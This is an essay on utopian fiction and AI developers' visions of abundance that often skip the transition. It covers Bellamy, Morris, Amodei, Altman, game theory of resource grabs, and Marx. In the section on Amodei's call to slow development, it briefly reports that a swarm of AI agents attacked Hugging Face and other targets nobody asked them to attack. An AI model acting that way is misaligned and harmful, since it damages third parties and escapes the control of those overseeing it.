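Callenbach wrote a prequel, *Ecotopia Emerging* (1981), to show how the secession came about. Vera Allwen, a politician, builds a new party around environmental survival, and the party's conflicts with Washington end in independence. The book shows the organisers, opponents and public quarrels that Weston only hears about afterwards. But it also has Lou Swift, a teenager who invents a very cheap solar cell. Some inventions do turn up when people need them, but if the story depends on the cell, most readers can't take the same path unless they find a similar inventor.

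Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) has no time skip. It begins in the 2020s with a heatwave that kills 20 million people in India and ends decades later with atmospheric carbon dioxide falling. A small international agency tries to persuade central banks to pay for carbon that people keep out of the atmosphere. The bankers refuse at first and agree only as conditions get worse. Meanwhile, saboteurs bring down about sixty aircraft in one day, and people fly less.

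Robinson has described the book as a best case that one could still believe in, and he acknowledges that more than the meetings mattered. But readers never learn exactly what the agency's secret wing did or how much of the success was due to it. If the bankers gave in because of violence, someone who copies only the agency's financial proposals should expect a worse result.

### Why writers make the break

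Fredric Jameson, a Marxist literary critic, discussed King Utopus's channel in *Of Islands and Trenches* (1977) and returned to the subject in *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005). He regarded the cut as part of what makes a utopia possible. He thought most people find it hard to believe in any alternative to the present economic system, and that a utopia counters this disbelief "by forcing us to think the break itself", more than by showing life afterwards. Jameson also observed that utopian writers tend to trace society's troubles to one root, such as money and private property for More, and then remove it, which leaves little for politics to do.

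This is partly right, because a writer who accepts only steps that look plausible today may well end up with the present plus a few reforms. Others defend utopias as a way to teach people what to want, which doesn't require a history either. But Morris gives some reason to doubt that a path would spoil the effect. His future is at least as strange as Bellamy's, and he still describes the conflict that led to it, including who shot whom.

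Robinson, who studied under Jameson, is more critical of the break. In his novel *Pacific Edge* (1990), a man trying to write a utopia complains that authors since More have relied on "rupture, clean cut, fresh start" to avoid dealing with history. He decides that "utopia" should mean the never-ending struggle for a better world. The speaker is a character, but Robinson's later fiction largely follows his advice. For readers who need to know what to do in the next five years, such as a ministry deciding on unemployment pay, his complaint matters more than Jameson's account of how a break can free the imagination.

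### Five questions for any vision

These questions work on company essays and policy papers as well as novels.

1. Who explains the past? It is usually a contented resident of the end state. Dr Leete says in *Equality* that he has made no special study of the period since college. Hammond at least quotes an eyewitness from the crowd in Trafalgar Square. It is a good sign if someone who lost out also gets to speak.

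2. How long is the explanation? In *Looking Backward*, Leete covers the transfer of the entire economy in a paragraph of about 250 words. The instalment of Morris's chapter dated 24 May 1890 was already a continuation, and Morris was still publishing the chapter on 14 June. Length proves little by itself, but it is suspicious if an author spends more words on the roofs than on the revolution.

3. Who resisted, and did they resist intelligently? The owners in *Looking Backward* do nothing. In *Equality*, some of them live on crusts "in the corners of their lonesome palaces" until they give up. Morris's upper classes have newspapers, officers and a plot with the leaders of both main parties, and they hold Manchester for a while. Real opponents would do something like this, and would probably hire lawyers as well.

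4. What did it cost, and who paid? Sometimes an author mentions a cost without counting it as one. Leete explains that the new order locked up for life the criminals it judged beyond reform, and prevented them from having children. He adds that publicly owned industry was compatible with as much racial separation as "the most bigoted local prejudices might demand". He presents both as problems solved, so readers need to make their own list of the people who were harmed.

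5. Could anything have gone otherwise? In *Equality*, West asks what would have happened if the capitalists had all stopped doing business on the day the revolutionaries took power. Leete says that the government would have requisitioned food and clothing and reached the same result sooner. Hammond concedes a little more. He thinks the government could have won at the time by using its army strategically, but he has no doubt about how things would have ended "in the long run". So even Morris allows a different battle without allowing a different future. A better answer would name a decision that could have led somewhere worse, and the people who had to make it. In Marta's story, the Senate could have rejected the dividend again in 2033, and she might now be looking for a third job instead of working in a school garden.

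## The strategic questions a vision without a path leaves unanswered

Someone who likes Marta's 2045 still has to decide what to support in 2027, and details like the swimming lake don't help much with that decision. An account of the years in between would help if it answered the six questions below. Each answer can be a forecast, a choice, a range, or an admission that nobody knows yet. The illustrations extend Marta's story and are also invented.

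### Six questions about the intervening years

A vision without a path doesn't show what has to come first. For example, a vision might have Washington and Beijing agree, four months after a cyberattack, to inspect each other's data centres. Their inspectors would need a way to tell what the chips are computing without copying the models that run on them. Four months might be enough to agree on the rest if engineers have already spent five years on that problem, but almost certainly not if they start the morning after the attack. A government that wants the treaty in 2034 therefore needs to fund that engineering work in 2029.

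One unanswered question is who holds power during the transition. An assembly runs Marta's town in 2045, but from 2033 to 2036 two AI companies are in court fighting the levy that pays for her dividend. If the tax office already runs on their models, the government needs its opponents' help to collect the money. A negotiated settlement might not fix this. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that bargaining can be efficient without being fair, and that powerful parties might use a head start to make their advantage permanent.

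A vision without a path leaves open who loses during the transition and for how long. Marta is 34 when the insurer dismisses her and 39 when Congress passes the dividend. If payments start only after the companies lose in court, she is 42. Unemployment benefits in most American states run out after about six months, a tenth of the shorter wait. A government that expects an eighteen-month gap might reasonably lend people money, but eight years of loans would leave them deep in debt.

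A vision without a path leaves open which steps are irreversible. Congress can cut the levy in any later budget, but a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model) can't get the copies back. If the model could help someone plan an attack on hospitals, it matters a great deal whether the hospitals repair their software before or after the company publishes the weights.

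What signs would make people change course? Suppose the Department of Labor decides in 2027 that it will start emergency payments if the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs falls by two percentage points within a year. If insurers lay off staff in 2028 and employment falls that far, officials can act without first arguing about whether the crisis is real. Without a threshold, they could keep arguing because someone will have an innocent explanation for each bad quarter.

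What happens if a step fails? Suppose a court strikes down the levy in 2036, after three years of dividend payments. The Treasury then has to borrow, find another tax or stop paying the dividend. If the senators who wrote the 2033 act had included a fallback tax, Marta could still pay her rent while they argued about a permanent replacement.

### The scramble before abundance

Deciding who holds power is especially hard just before abundance arrives, when a commanding lead might decide who owns most of it. Some writers hope the prospect of plenty will calm everyone down. The introduction to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes a future in which humanity has a thousand times its present resources. Fighting over them might seem silly then, because cooperating would be a safer way to be better off. In an essay with the same title, Drexler (2024)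 argues that such prospects can reduce greed and conflict even if dividing the resources is zero-sum, meaning one party's gain is another's loss.

A small example with illustrative numbers shows when this works. If two blocs of countries both wait, each is guaranteed 500 units of resources. A bloc can instead try to grab more, perhaps by sabotaging its rival's data centres. It gets 800 units if the grab succeeds and 50 if it fails.

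Suppose a grab has a 70% chance of success. On average it brings in 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 50 = 575 units, which is more than 500. A bloc that values resources *linearly*, with every unit worth the same to it, will grab.

Now suppose the bloc values resources at their square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. The secure 500 is worth √500 ≈ 22.4. Grabbing has an expected value of 0.7 × √800 + 0.3 × √50 ≈ 21.9, so this bloc waits, though the difference is small.

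| Chance that a grab succeeds | Linear bloc (waiting is worth 500) | Square-root bloc (waiting is worth 22.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Grabbing is worth 425: it waits | Grabbing is worth 17.7: it waits |
| 70% | Grabbing is worth 575: it grabs | Grabbing is worth 21.9: it waits |
| 75% | Grabbing is worth 612.5: it grabs | Grabbing is worth 23.0: it grabs |

The linear bloc grabs whenever the chance of success is above 60%, and the square-root bloc whenever it is above about 72%.

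Making everyone a thousand times richer does not change either threshold. The linear bloc would be comparing 575,000 with 500,000. For the square-root bloc, the value of every outcome would rise about 32-fold, so their order would stay the same. Abundance would restrain a bloc that wanted nothing beyond 400 units, because once it had them it could only lose by gambling. The survey's abundance cluster assumes actors somewhat like this, who get less and less from each extra unit and care more about what they have than about being ahead. But a government that wants to be the strongest will still want that when everyone is rich, because only one country can be the strongest.

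*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more careful argument. By default, states like the US and China might compete for a larger share of the world's resources, perhaps sabotaging each other along the way. But if cooperation is what leads to abundance, a smaller share of an enormous total could be worth more than they should expect to get by competing. If peace would raise each bloc's share from 500 to 600, and a successful grab still brought only 800, even the linear bloc would wait at a 70% chance of success, because 600 is more than the 575 it could expect from a grab. But if the winner of a scramble would enjoy the same growth, that bloc would still be tempted to grab.

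The example also assumes that the 500 is secure. Suppose the square-root bloc suspects that its rival will grab first and leave it with 50, and believes that its own grab would prevent this. If its grab has a 70% chance of success, it will grab even if it sees only about a 3% chance that its rival will do so first. Two cautious blocs that would rather wait could therefore end up fighting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, calls a similar situation "Preemption". Both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will race to victory while it pauses. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

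The risk of a disaster that ruins both sides deters a grab less than one might hope. The paper uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. If a grab had that chance of leaving everyone with nothing, its average value to the linear bloc would fall from 575 to about 489, and the bloc would wait at 70%. But this assumes that waiting avoids the danger. If the rival races anyway, a bloc that waits still faces much of the risk and has no chance of the prize.

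Three things would reduce the incentive to grab:

- Defence lowers the chance that a grab succeeds. At 50%, both kinds of bloc wait.
- Verification lets each bloc see that the other is not preparing to grab, which could keep suspicion below the 3% at which the cautious bloc gives up on peace.
- Credible sharing makes the 500 something that a bloc can count on before it exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that new technologies for making commitments and enforcing treaties could help with this.

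A smaller gesture, such as sharing safety information with a rival, might also help. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), this would signal that a state wants to cooperate and avoid a race. The paper cites the precedent of permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and were shared with the Soviet Union. Such a signal could reduce suspicion, but it wouldn't make data centres harder to sabotage.

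All three safeguards have to be in place before a grab becomes tempting, which may be well before anyone is rich.

### The case for leaving the path out

Not every vision needs to answer questions like these. The French philosopher Miguel Abensour, writing about William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, said that the purpose of a utopia was "the education of desire". Utopia should teach people to "desire better, to desire more" and above all to desire differently, he says in a passage quoted in Perry Anderson's *Arguments Within English Marxism* (1980). The historian E. P. Thompson took up the idea in a 1977 postscript to his biography of Morris. He thought that socialists should help people find out what they want and challenge them to want other things, because science can't tell anyone what to desire. On this view, a reader can reject all the arrangements Morris describes and still wonder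 afterward why work has to be unpleasant.

The sociologist Ruth Levitas treats utopia as a method. Levitas (2017), in *Where there is no vision, the people perish*, argues that most utopias are hypotheses and not plans, and that people should expect to criticise and revise them. Her method has three parts:

- The architectural part is to imagine a different society, including its institutions and how it would feel to live there.
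- The archaeological part is to dig out the pictures of a good society that lie hidden in existing policies and politics, and to criticise those as well.
- The ontological part is to ask what each picture assumes about human nature and what makes people happy.

Levitas says in the abstract of an earlier lecture, *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society* (2007), that the danger of utopia comes mainly from treating it as a goal instead of a method.

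This kind of vision can supply standards for judging the present. Levitas imagines a society built around care, then looks back at how countries measure their economies today. Gross domestic product goes up when people buy cigarettes and again when hospitals treat the resulting diseases, but it ignores informal care of children and the elderly. Her criticism is useful even if no one finds a way to the society she imagines. Marta's 2045 could supply a standard too. If the mornings in the school garden are a large part of what makes her life good, a government that only sends people money is missing something.

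A vision may also motivate people. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says that dwelling on catastrophe can paralyse some people, and that having something to aim for can keep them engaged. Levitas, in *Marxism, Romanticism and Utopia*, similarly argues that people have little reason to struggle for change unless they believe the world could become better. This is plausible, but feeling motivated did little to help Taylor's students who pictured getting a good grade.

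Anderson's more basic objection is that neither Abensour nor Thompson explains what "desire" means, and that the word could justify a desire for death and destruction as easily as one for life and liberty. Thompson did accept that people could criticise a utopia, but he wanted them to do it more as they would criticise literature than political theory. That approach seems right for judging whether a life in 2045 would be worth living, but it is much less suitable for judging whether two blocs would fight before then.

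Even sympathetic readers worry that a vision can become a substitute for action. Levitas cites the critic Raymond Williams's warning that such a utopia can settle into sentimental longing and become a way of putting up with the present. She agrees that educating desire is pointless unless it informs what people do. She also reports John Goode's view that *News from Nowhere* fails because its transition does not connect the dream well enough with the present. The book has a whole chapter about the revolution, so Goode's criticism suggests that a path is of limited use if readers can't see where they would join it.

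The defence works when an author only asks readers to imagine, compare and judge, but not when the author uses the end state to justify what people should do or put up with now. If an AI company asks a town to accept layoffs because a dividend will follow, the townspeople can fairly ask when it will follow and who will vote for it. The defence also doesn't cover predictions about behaviour. "Abundance will make rivals cooperate" is a claim about what particular governments will do at a particular time, and it may be false even if everyone would welcome the result.

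Shared standards also cannot settle a choice between two routes to the same future. Levitas accepts something close to this when she writes that the problem of the future is "not so much ethical as political". A senator who wanted exactly the life that Marta has in 2045 could still have voted against the dividend in 2031, believing that a better bill would pass two years later.

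## How AI developers describe the years before abundance

The people who run AI companies will have considerable influence over the years before abundance, and several have published accounts of the future they expect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has written the most. In 2024 he wrote mainly about the good outcome, but by November 2026 he was proposing laws to slow the AI industry down.

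### Amodei's essay of 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about the world after "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, but he deliberately set aside its timing and the years before it to ask what could happen in the 5 to 10 years afterwards.

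For medicine, he does describe a path, in enough detail that readers can dispute each step. He guesses that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of the progress in biology. Powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that anyone could fit a century into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for others. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and points out that regulators took only nine months to approve the Covid vaccines.

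Amodei offers a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, African income would rise from his figure of about $2,000 per person to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up would take at least the full decade, and longer if Africa's population kept growing. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and Amodei admits that some governments may not want the help.

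Amodei's section on peace comes closest to a full transition path. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, keeps chips from its adversaries, builds military superiority, and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Eventually its adversaries decide they are better off taking the offer too. Amodei identifies the actors and gives a rough order of events, but he doesn't explain what the adversaries do while they are falling behind. In the earlier example of two blocs, fear of what a rival might do was enough to make a cautious bloc grab first.

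Amodei discusses work last and says the least about it, citing "a lack of clear answers". He expects people to keep their jobs at first by doing the 10% that AI can't do. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the present economy stops making sense. A universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, or AI systems might run an economy of their own and hand out resources to people. He doesn't say when the first period would end or how people would pay their rent at the start of the second.

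He also explains why he wrote about benefits when Anthropic usually talks about risks. He says fear isn't enough to motivate people, and they need something to fight for. He had held back because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science fiction fan. He also thought that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. That last reason is a good argument for writing about the transition, because if the benefits are coming anyway and the dangers depend on choices, readers most need to know who will make those choices and when.

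### Altman's tax, and what became of it

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had been more definite three years earlier. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he expected AI to do almost all work within decades and proposed an American Equity Fund to share the proceeds. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value into the fund in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land.

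Altman put American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade, less 15% because of the tax, which makes $136 trillion. A 2.5% levy on that raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 a year for each of 250 million adults. (Altman says about $13,500.)

He also proposed lower rates for the early years, rising to 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% since the law passed. This would give companies time to adjust, but it would tie the size of the payments to growth rather than to the number of people who have lost their jobs.

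In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman dates AI agents that do real cognitive work to 2025, systems that produce new insights to 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful tasks in the physical world to 2027. He gives no year-by-year timeline for how people's lives will change. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before, and that gradual changes will add up to a new social contract over a few decades. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He proposes no tax rate this time, which makes his account of the transition vaguer than his earlier one.

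Other developers say less about the transition. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta writes in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that the rest of this decade will probably determine whether superintelligence empowers individuals or replaces large parts of society. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant, and criticises rivals who would automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. But if the insurer that employs Marta has the same assistant she does, it is hard to see why the company would keep paying her. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI concentrates in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) on keeping AI under human control and applying it in areas such as medicine and clean energy.

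Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told interviewers in 2025 that AI could bring "radical abundance" and that sharing it fairly was more of a political question. The same year, Elon Musk said that work could become optional in 10 to 20 years, with a "universal high income" and considerable disruption on the way. Both men have readily given dates for the technology, though it would be unfair to expect detailed tax plans in an interview.

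### Amodei turns to job losses

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the dangerous years before abundance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

*The Adolescence of Technology* gives more precise warnings about work than Amodei's 2024 essay did. In it, he repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also withdraws much of his earlier reassurance. In 2024 he argued that people could rely for a time on the 10% of a job that AI couldn't do. He now points out that AI companies look for these gaps, train the next model on them, and often close them within months. He had also argued that even if AI were better at everything, people could find work by specialising in whatever they were least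 bad at. He now thinks this argument fails if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even the small cost of dealing with a person might exceed what the person adds.

He suggests five remedies:

- collecting better data on job losses as they happen
- steering companies towards doing more with the same staff
- reassigning employees, and perhaps paying them long after their work has stopped being worth the money
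- more giving by rich people
- progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies.

Only the fourth measure comes with a figure, a pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei describes all five as ways to buy time, and hopes that by the time they run out, people can use AI to restructure markets to work for everyone. The last step therefore depends on advice from AI that doesn't exist yet. The advice may be excellent, but nobody can examine it in advance, and the AI's owners will have an interest in what it recommends.

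Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) presented policy ideas for further study. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) made some firmer proposals. One is wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. This would help a claims handler who becomes a receptionist, but not her colleague who finds no job. He also wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

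Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also matches its proposed responses to the level of unemployment. At 10%, the priority is to expand unemployment insurance, with extra help for the worst-hit sectors and for basic needs. At unprecedented levels, governments would need new taxes and perhaps a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund, though Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers there. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* presumes that this higher tier begins above 25%.

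These thresholds are an improvement, but the unemployment rate is a poor indicator because it can fall while jobs disappear, as it did in November 2026.

Amodei became less optimistic about medicine too. In 2024 he thought that trials and approval might take about a year for a drug that worked well. In June 2026 he said that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and warned that AI would overload the system unless agencies reformed it. He also listed reforms, such as deciding now what evidence regulators would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests.

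### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, published in September 2026, presents a model of the American economy up to 2030. Users can enter their own guesses about how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the model's three ready-made scenarios.

NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* gives the figures for the most extreme scenario. By 2030, the economy is growing by 15.4% a year and is 32.4% larger than it would be without AI, but unemployment is 11.9%. The overall gain is almost three times what workers in cognitive occupations lose. In theory, a transfer of around 9% of GDP would restore their incomes, though the researchers note that no country has made transfers on that scale after a technology displaced workers. Amodei's January essay implies an American GDP of about $30 trillion,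 so a transfer of that share today would cost about $2.7 trillion a year, which even very generous founders could not cover for long.

The scenario also provides a test of Altman's equity fund. Suppose Congress had passed it in mid-2026. The model's economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so with AI it would be about 43% larger by 2030 than when the law passed. That is short of the 50% growth Altman requires before the fund collects its full rate. The delay would come at a very bad time, with nearly one worker in eight unemployed, although smaller payments would already have begun and the economy would pass 50% within months at that speed.

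The model is too optimistic about wages outside cognitive occupations. They end up 33.6% higher than without AI, because AI doesn't directly affect those jobs and workers for them become relatively scarce. According to Inc. Russia, the model leaves out robotics, financial crises and geopolitics. But Amodei argued in January that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots, and that physical work might not stay safe for long.

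Anthropic economist Peter McCrory told Axios, for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that part of their value is in planning. A treasury, for example, could take the 9% figure and ask which taxes would raise it. But the scenarios cover only the economic results of assumptions about technology, so someone else has to add political and legal events such as elections and lawsuits.

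### From "untenable" to a three-step plan

In January, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

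1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei says the steps don't have to come strictly in order, but the first makes the others more credible because it lets outsiders verify what companies do. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making AI safe could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

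In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. It also outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Other developers offered encouraging but limited support. Altman said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

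Governments were harder to convince. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The third step is difficult, as Xi's complaint suggests, because Amodei wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington continues to deny it advanced chips. By November, Amodei could at least welcome an agreement between the two governments on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

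thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to something more basic. He complains that Amodei asserts, and doesn't argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job carefully. If that is false, an extra year or two might be far too short.

The table covers the written texts.

| Author and date | Time span | Disruptions named | Who deals with them | Measure with a date or sum |
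|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Decades | Power moves from workers to owners | Congress | 2.5% levy; about $13,500 a year per adult |
| Amodei, 2024 | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Human work eventually loses its economic value; conflict with autocracies | A coalition of democracies; society at large | None for lost jobs |
| Altman, 2025 | Into the 2030s | Whole classes of jobs disappear | Society, gradually | None |
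| Zuckerberg, 2025 | The rest of the decade | AI could replace large parts of society | Developers and individual users | None |
| Suleyman, 2025 | Varies by field | People could lose control of AI | Developers | None for lost jobs |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 1–5 years for job losses | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; extreme wealth | Companies, donors and governments | Founders give away 80% of their wealth |
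| Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | Powerful AI in perhaps a year or two | Lasting job loss; attacks using AI | Mainly governments | Expanded unemployment insurance at 10% unemployment |
| Amodei, September 2026 | 6–12 months until a dangerous swarm | Loss of control; cyberattacks | AI companies, then governments | Evaluators now; an extra year or two |

### What Amodei's dates imply together

The dates in Amodei's essays give a rough timeline. His 2025 prediction about entry-level jobs covers 2026 to 2030. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, which means 2027 or 2028. The great benefits he described in his 2024 essay would follow 5 to 10 years later, between 2032 and 2038. Marta, who loses her job in 2028, could be 44 before the abundance arrives.

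These dates are all guesses, and Amodei says powerful AI could take considerably longer, but the order of events matters more than the exact years. Layoffs come first, but he expects the tax base for income support to come from fast growth. In the extreme scenario, growth and layoffs happen together, so a government could tax the growth to support people who lose their jobs. If companies cut staff before output rises much, the government would have to borrow to provide that support.

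Amodei also gives good reasons to doubt that Congress would act in time. In January he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and light regulation because there is so much money in AI. In June he was more hopeful, because public anger about AI had made politicians unusually open to new ideas. Anthropic released a legislative proposal for testing AI models at the same time, but for income support Amodei only lists possible taxes and does not explain who would vote for them.

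People outside the United States get even less. Revenue from taxes on American AI companies would not automatically reach a dismissed call-centre worker in Manila. Amodei suggests that members of his democratic coalition should coordinate their economic support, which might help her if the Philippines joins and the richer members are willing to pay.

### Do the gaps serve the companies?

A cynical reader might say that developers avoid describing the transition in detail because they need investors, customers and friendly politicians, and a detailed account would show how much the developers themselves would have to pay. In January, Amodei imagined a world in which AI companies, chip makers and related firms were worth about $30 trillion and took in $3 trillion a year. Altman's 2.5% levy would cost those firms $750 billion a year, a quarter of their revenue. According to Outlook India's *Why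 AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share offering around the time that Amodei called for a slower pace.

But if Amodei were simply acting out of self-interest, we would expect him to stay silent about job losses, and he has been more vocal about them than most of his critics. Some people think alarm is also good marketing. Quartz read the January essay partly as a positioning statement, and Alberto mentions the view that the September essay was a ploy ahead of the share offering. This may be true, but if reassurance and alarm both count as evidence of self-interest, almost anything a chief executive writes would count too.

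Anthropic's firm commitments, such as admitting evaluators, are ones it can carry out alone. The tax on AI companies, which could cost it far more, has no rate. That fits the cynical explanation, though a company that proposed its own tax rate would also attract suspicion, perhaps rightly.

It is fair to say that most of *Machines of Loving Grace* and Zuckerberg's short statement lack a transition path because they were not meant as plans. Amodei offers his essay as guesses and as a "starting prompt" for a group of experts who could do better. This explanation does not fit the 2026 texts. In January Amodei said that he was beginning to make a "battle plan", and in September he proposed a three-step plan. He also uses the benefits of AI to argue against stopping its development, so he should explain how to reach them.

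Neither explanation covers everything. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* found the same gap in the work of philosophers and forum writers, most of whom have no AI company to protect, so commercial interest is probably not the main reason developers leave out the transition. It better explains the missing tax rate, because Altman named one in 2021, when OpenAI was much smaller.

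## The unspecified transition in socialist and revolutionary thought

For most of the nineteenth century, socialists left out the transition to the society they wanted, in two opposite ways. Charles Fourier, Robert Owen and Henri de Saint-Simon described the new society in detail and expected people to adopt it once they saw how good it was. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels explained at length why capitalism would end, but mostly refused to describe what would replace it. A party of Marx's followers took power in Russia in 1917, so this is one of the few cases where historians can try to measure the consequences of leaving the transition unspecified.

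### Persuasion and example

Fourier planned communities of about 1,600 people and needed a rich backer to pay for the first one. He asked the banker Jacques Laffitte, who politely declined, according to the socialist education site Liberation School. Saint-Simon wanted bankers to direct all production by controlling credit, and a new form of Christianity to hold society together.

Owen had more practical results to show. In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels describes Owen's cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, where the population grew to 2,500. Employees worked ten and a half hours a day while competitors demanded 13 or 14, and Owen paid full wages through a four-month stoppage. The owners still made more than £300,000 in profit, on top of a 5% return on their capital.

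Even an example as good as New Lanark did not change society by itself. Statesmen and princes listened to Owen approvingly, but he had to campaign for five years to get even a law limiting the hours of women and children in factories. When he began to attack private property, polite society shunned him, and he lost his fortune on communist settlements in America. Owen had shown at New Lanark that shorter hours could be profitable, but this gave other owners no reason to give up their mills.

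Engels accused Saint-Simon, Fourier and Owen of treating socialism as a truth that would conquer the world by its own power once somebody discovered it. A genius could then have discovered it 500 years earlier and spared humanity much suffering. They appealed to everyone at once rather than to the working class, which Engels thought had the strongest reason to act but was too undeveloped around 1800 to do so. He was therefore objecting that their plans left out who would bring about socialism and when.

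This criticism is a little unfair to Owen, as Engels partly admits. He says Owen introduced cooperative shops and workshops as "transition measures", along with exchanges where people traded goods for notes valued in hours of work. Engels thought the exchanges were bound to fail, but credited Owen with treating them as a first step.

William Morris, whose own utopia includes a long civil war, repeated the general criticism in *Socialism: Its Growth and Outcome* (1893), which he wrote with Ernest Belfort Bax. They wrote that the early socialists had not learned to see the sequence of events that forces change on people, whether they notice it or not. This view gives the transition a history, but it is rather like the account Dr Leete gives in Bellamy's *Looking Backward*.

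### Why Marx wrote no recipes

When a Paris journal complained that Marx only analysed existing facts, he replied sarcastically in the 1873 *Afterword to the Second German Edition* of *Capital* that he had apparently failed to write recipes "for the cook-shops of the future". He then quoted a Russian reviewer who had understood him better. The reviewer wrote that Marx only had to prove that the present order was necessary and that another must inevitably follow it, "whether men believe or do not believe it".

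If that is right, nobody has to design a path. A party would only need to know roughly where history was going and be ready when it got there. Engels added that the more completely the utopians worked out their systems, the more they drifted into fantasy. A better argument for leaving out details is that people in 1950 would know things that nobody knew in 1873, and shouldn't have to follow instructions written without that knowledge. But this argument applies mainly to the distant future, and is a poor reason for having no plan to supply bread in the first winter after a revolution.

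Marx and Engels gave some detail about the transition. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), they listed ten measures for a workers' government in an advanced country, including a steep income tax, a state bank and free schooling. In an 1872 preface, they said they no longer placed any special emphasis on the list.

Marx said most about the transition in notes he didn't write for publication. The notes criticised a draft programme for two German workers' parties that were about to merge in 1875. Marx thought the draft was terrible, and one of his complaints was that it covered neither the transition period nor the future state of communist society. His followers thought publishing the notes would be unhelpful, so the notes appeared only in 1891.

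Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* gives the sequence in three parts:

1. A period of revolutionary transformation comes between capitalism and communism. During it, Marx writes, the state "can be nothing but the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat", meaning rule by the working class.
2. In the first phase of communism, society owns the means of production and pays people according to how much they work.
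3. In a higher phase, when work has become something people want to do and goods are plentiful, people contribute what they can and take what they need.

Marx describes the first phase most concretely. Suppose someone works 40 hours and society keeps back 10 of them to replace machinery, expand production, insure against disasters, and provide for administration, schools, health care and people who can't work. (The numbers are invented, but the deductions are Marx's.) The worker gets a certificate for 30 hours and exchanges it for goods that took 30 hours to make. A colleague with four children gets the same certificate for the same work, so each member of that family has less than in a smaller family. Marx calls this a defect that is unavoidable in a society that has only just emerged from capitalism.

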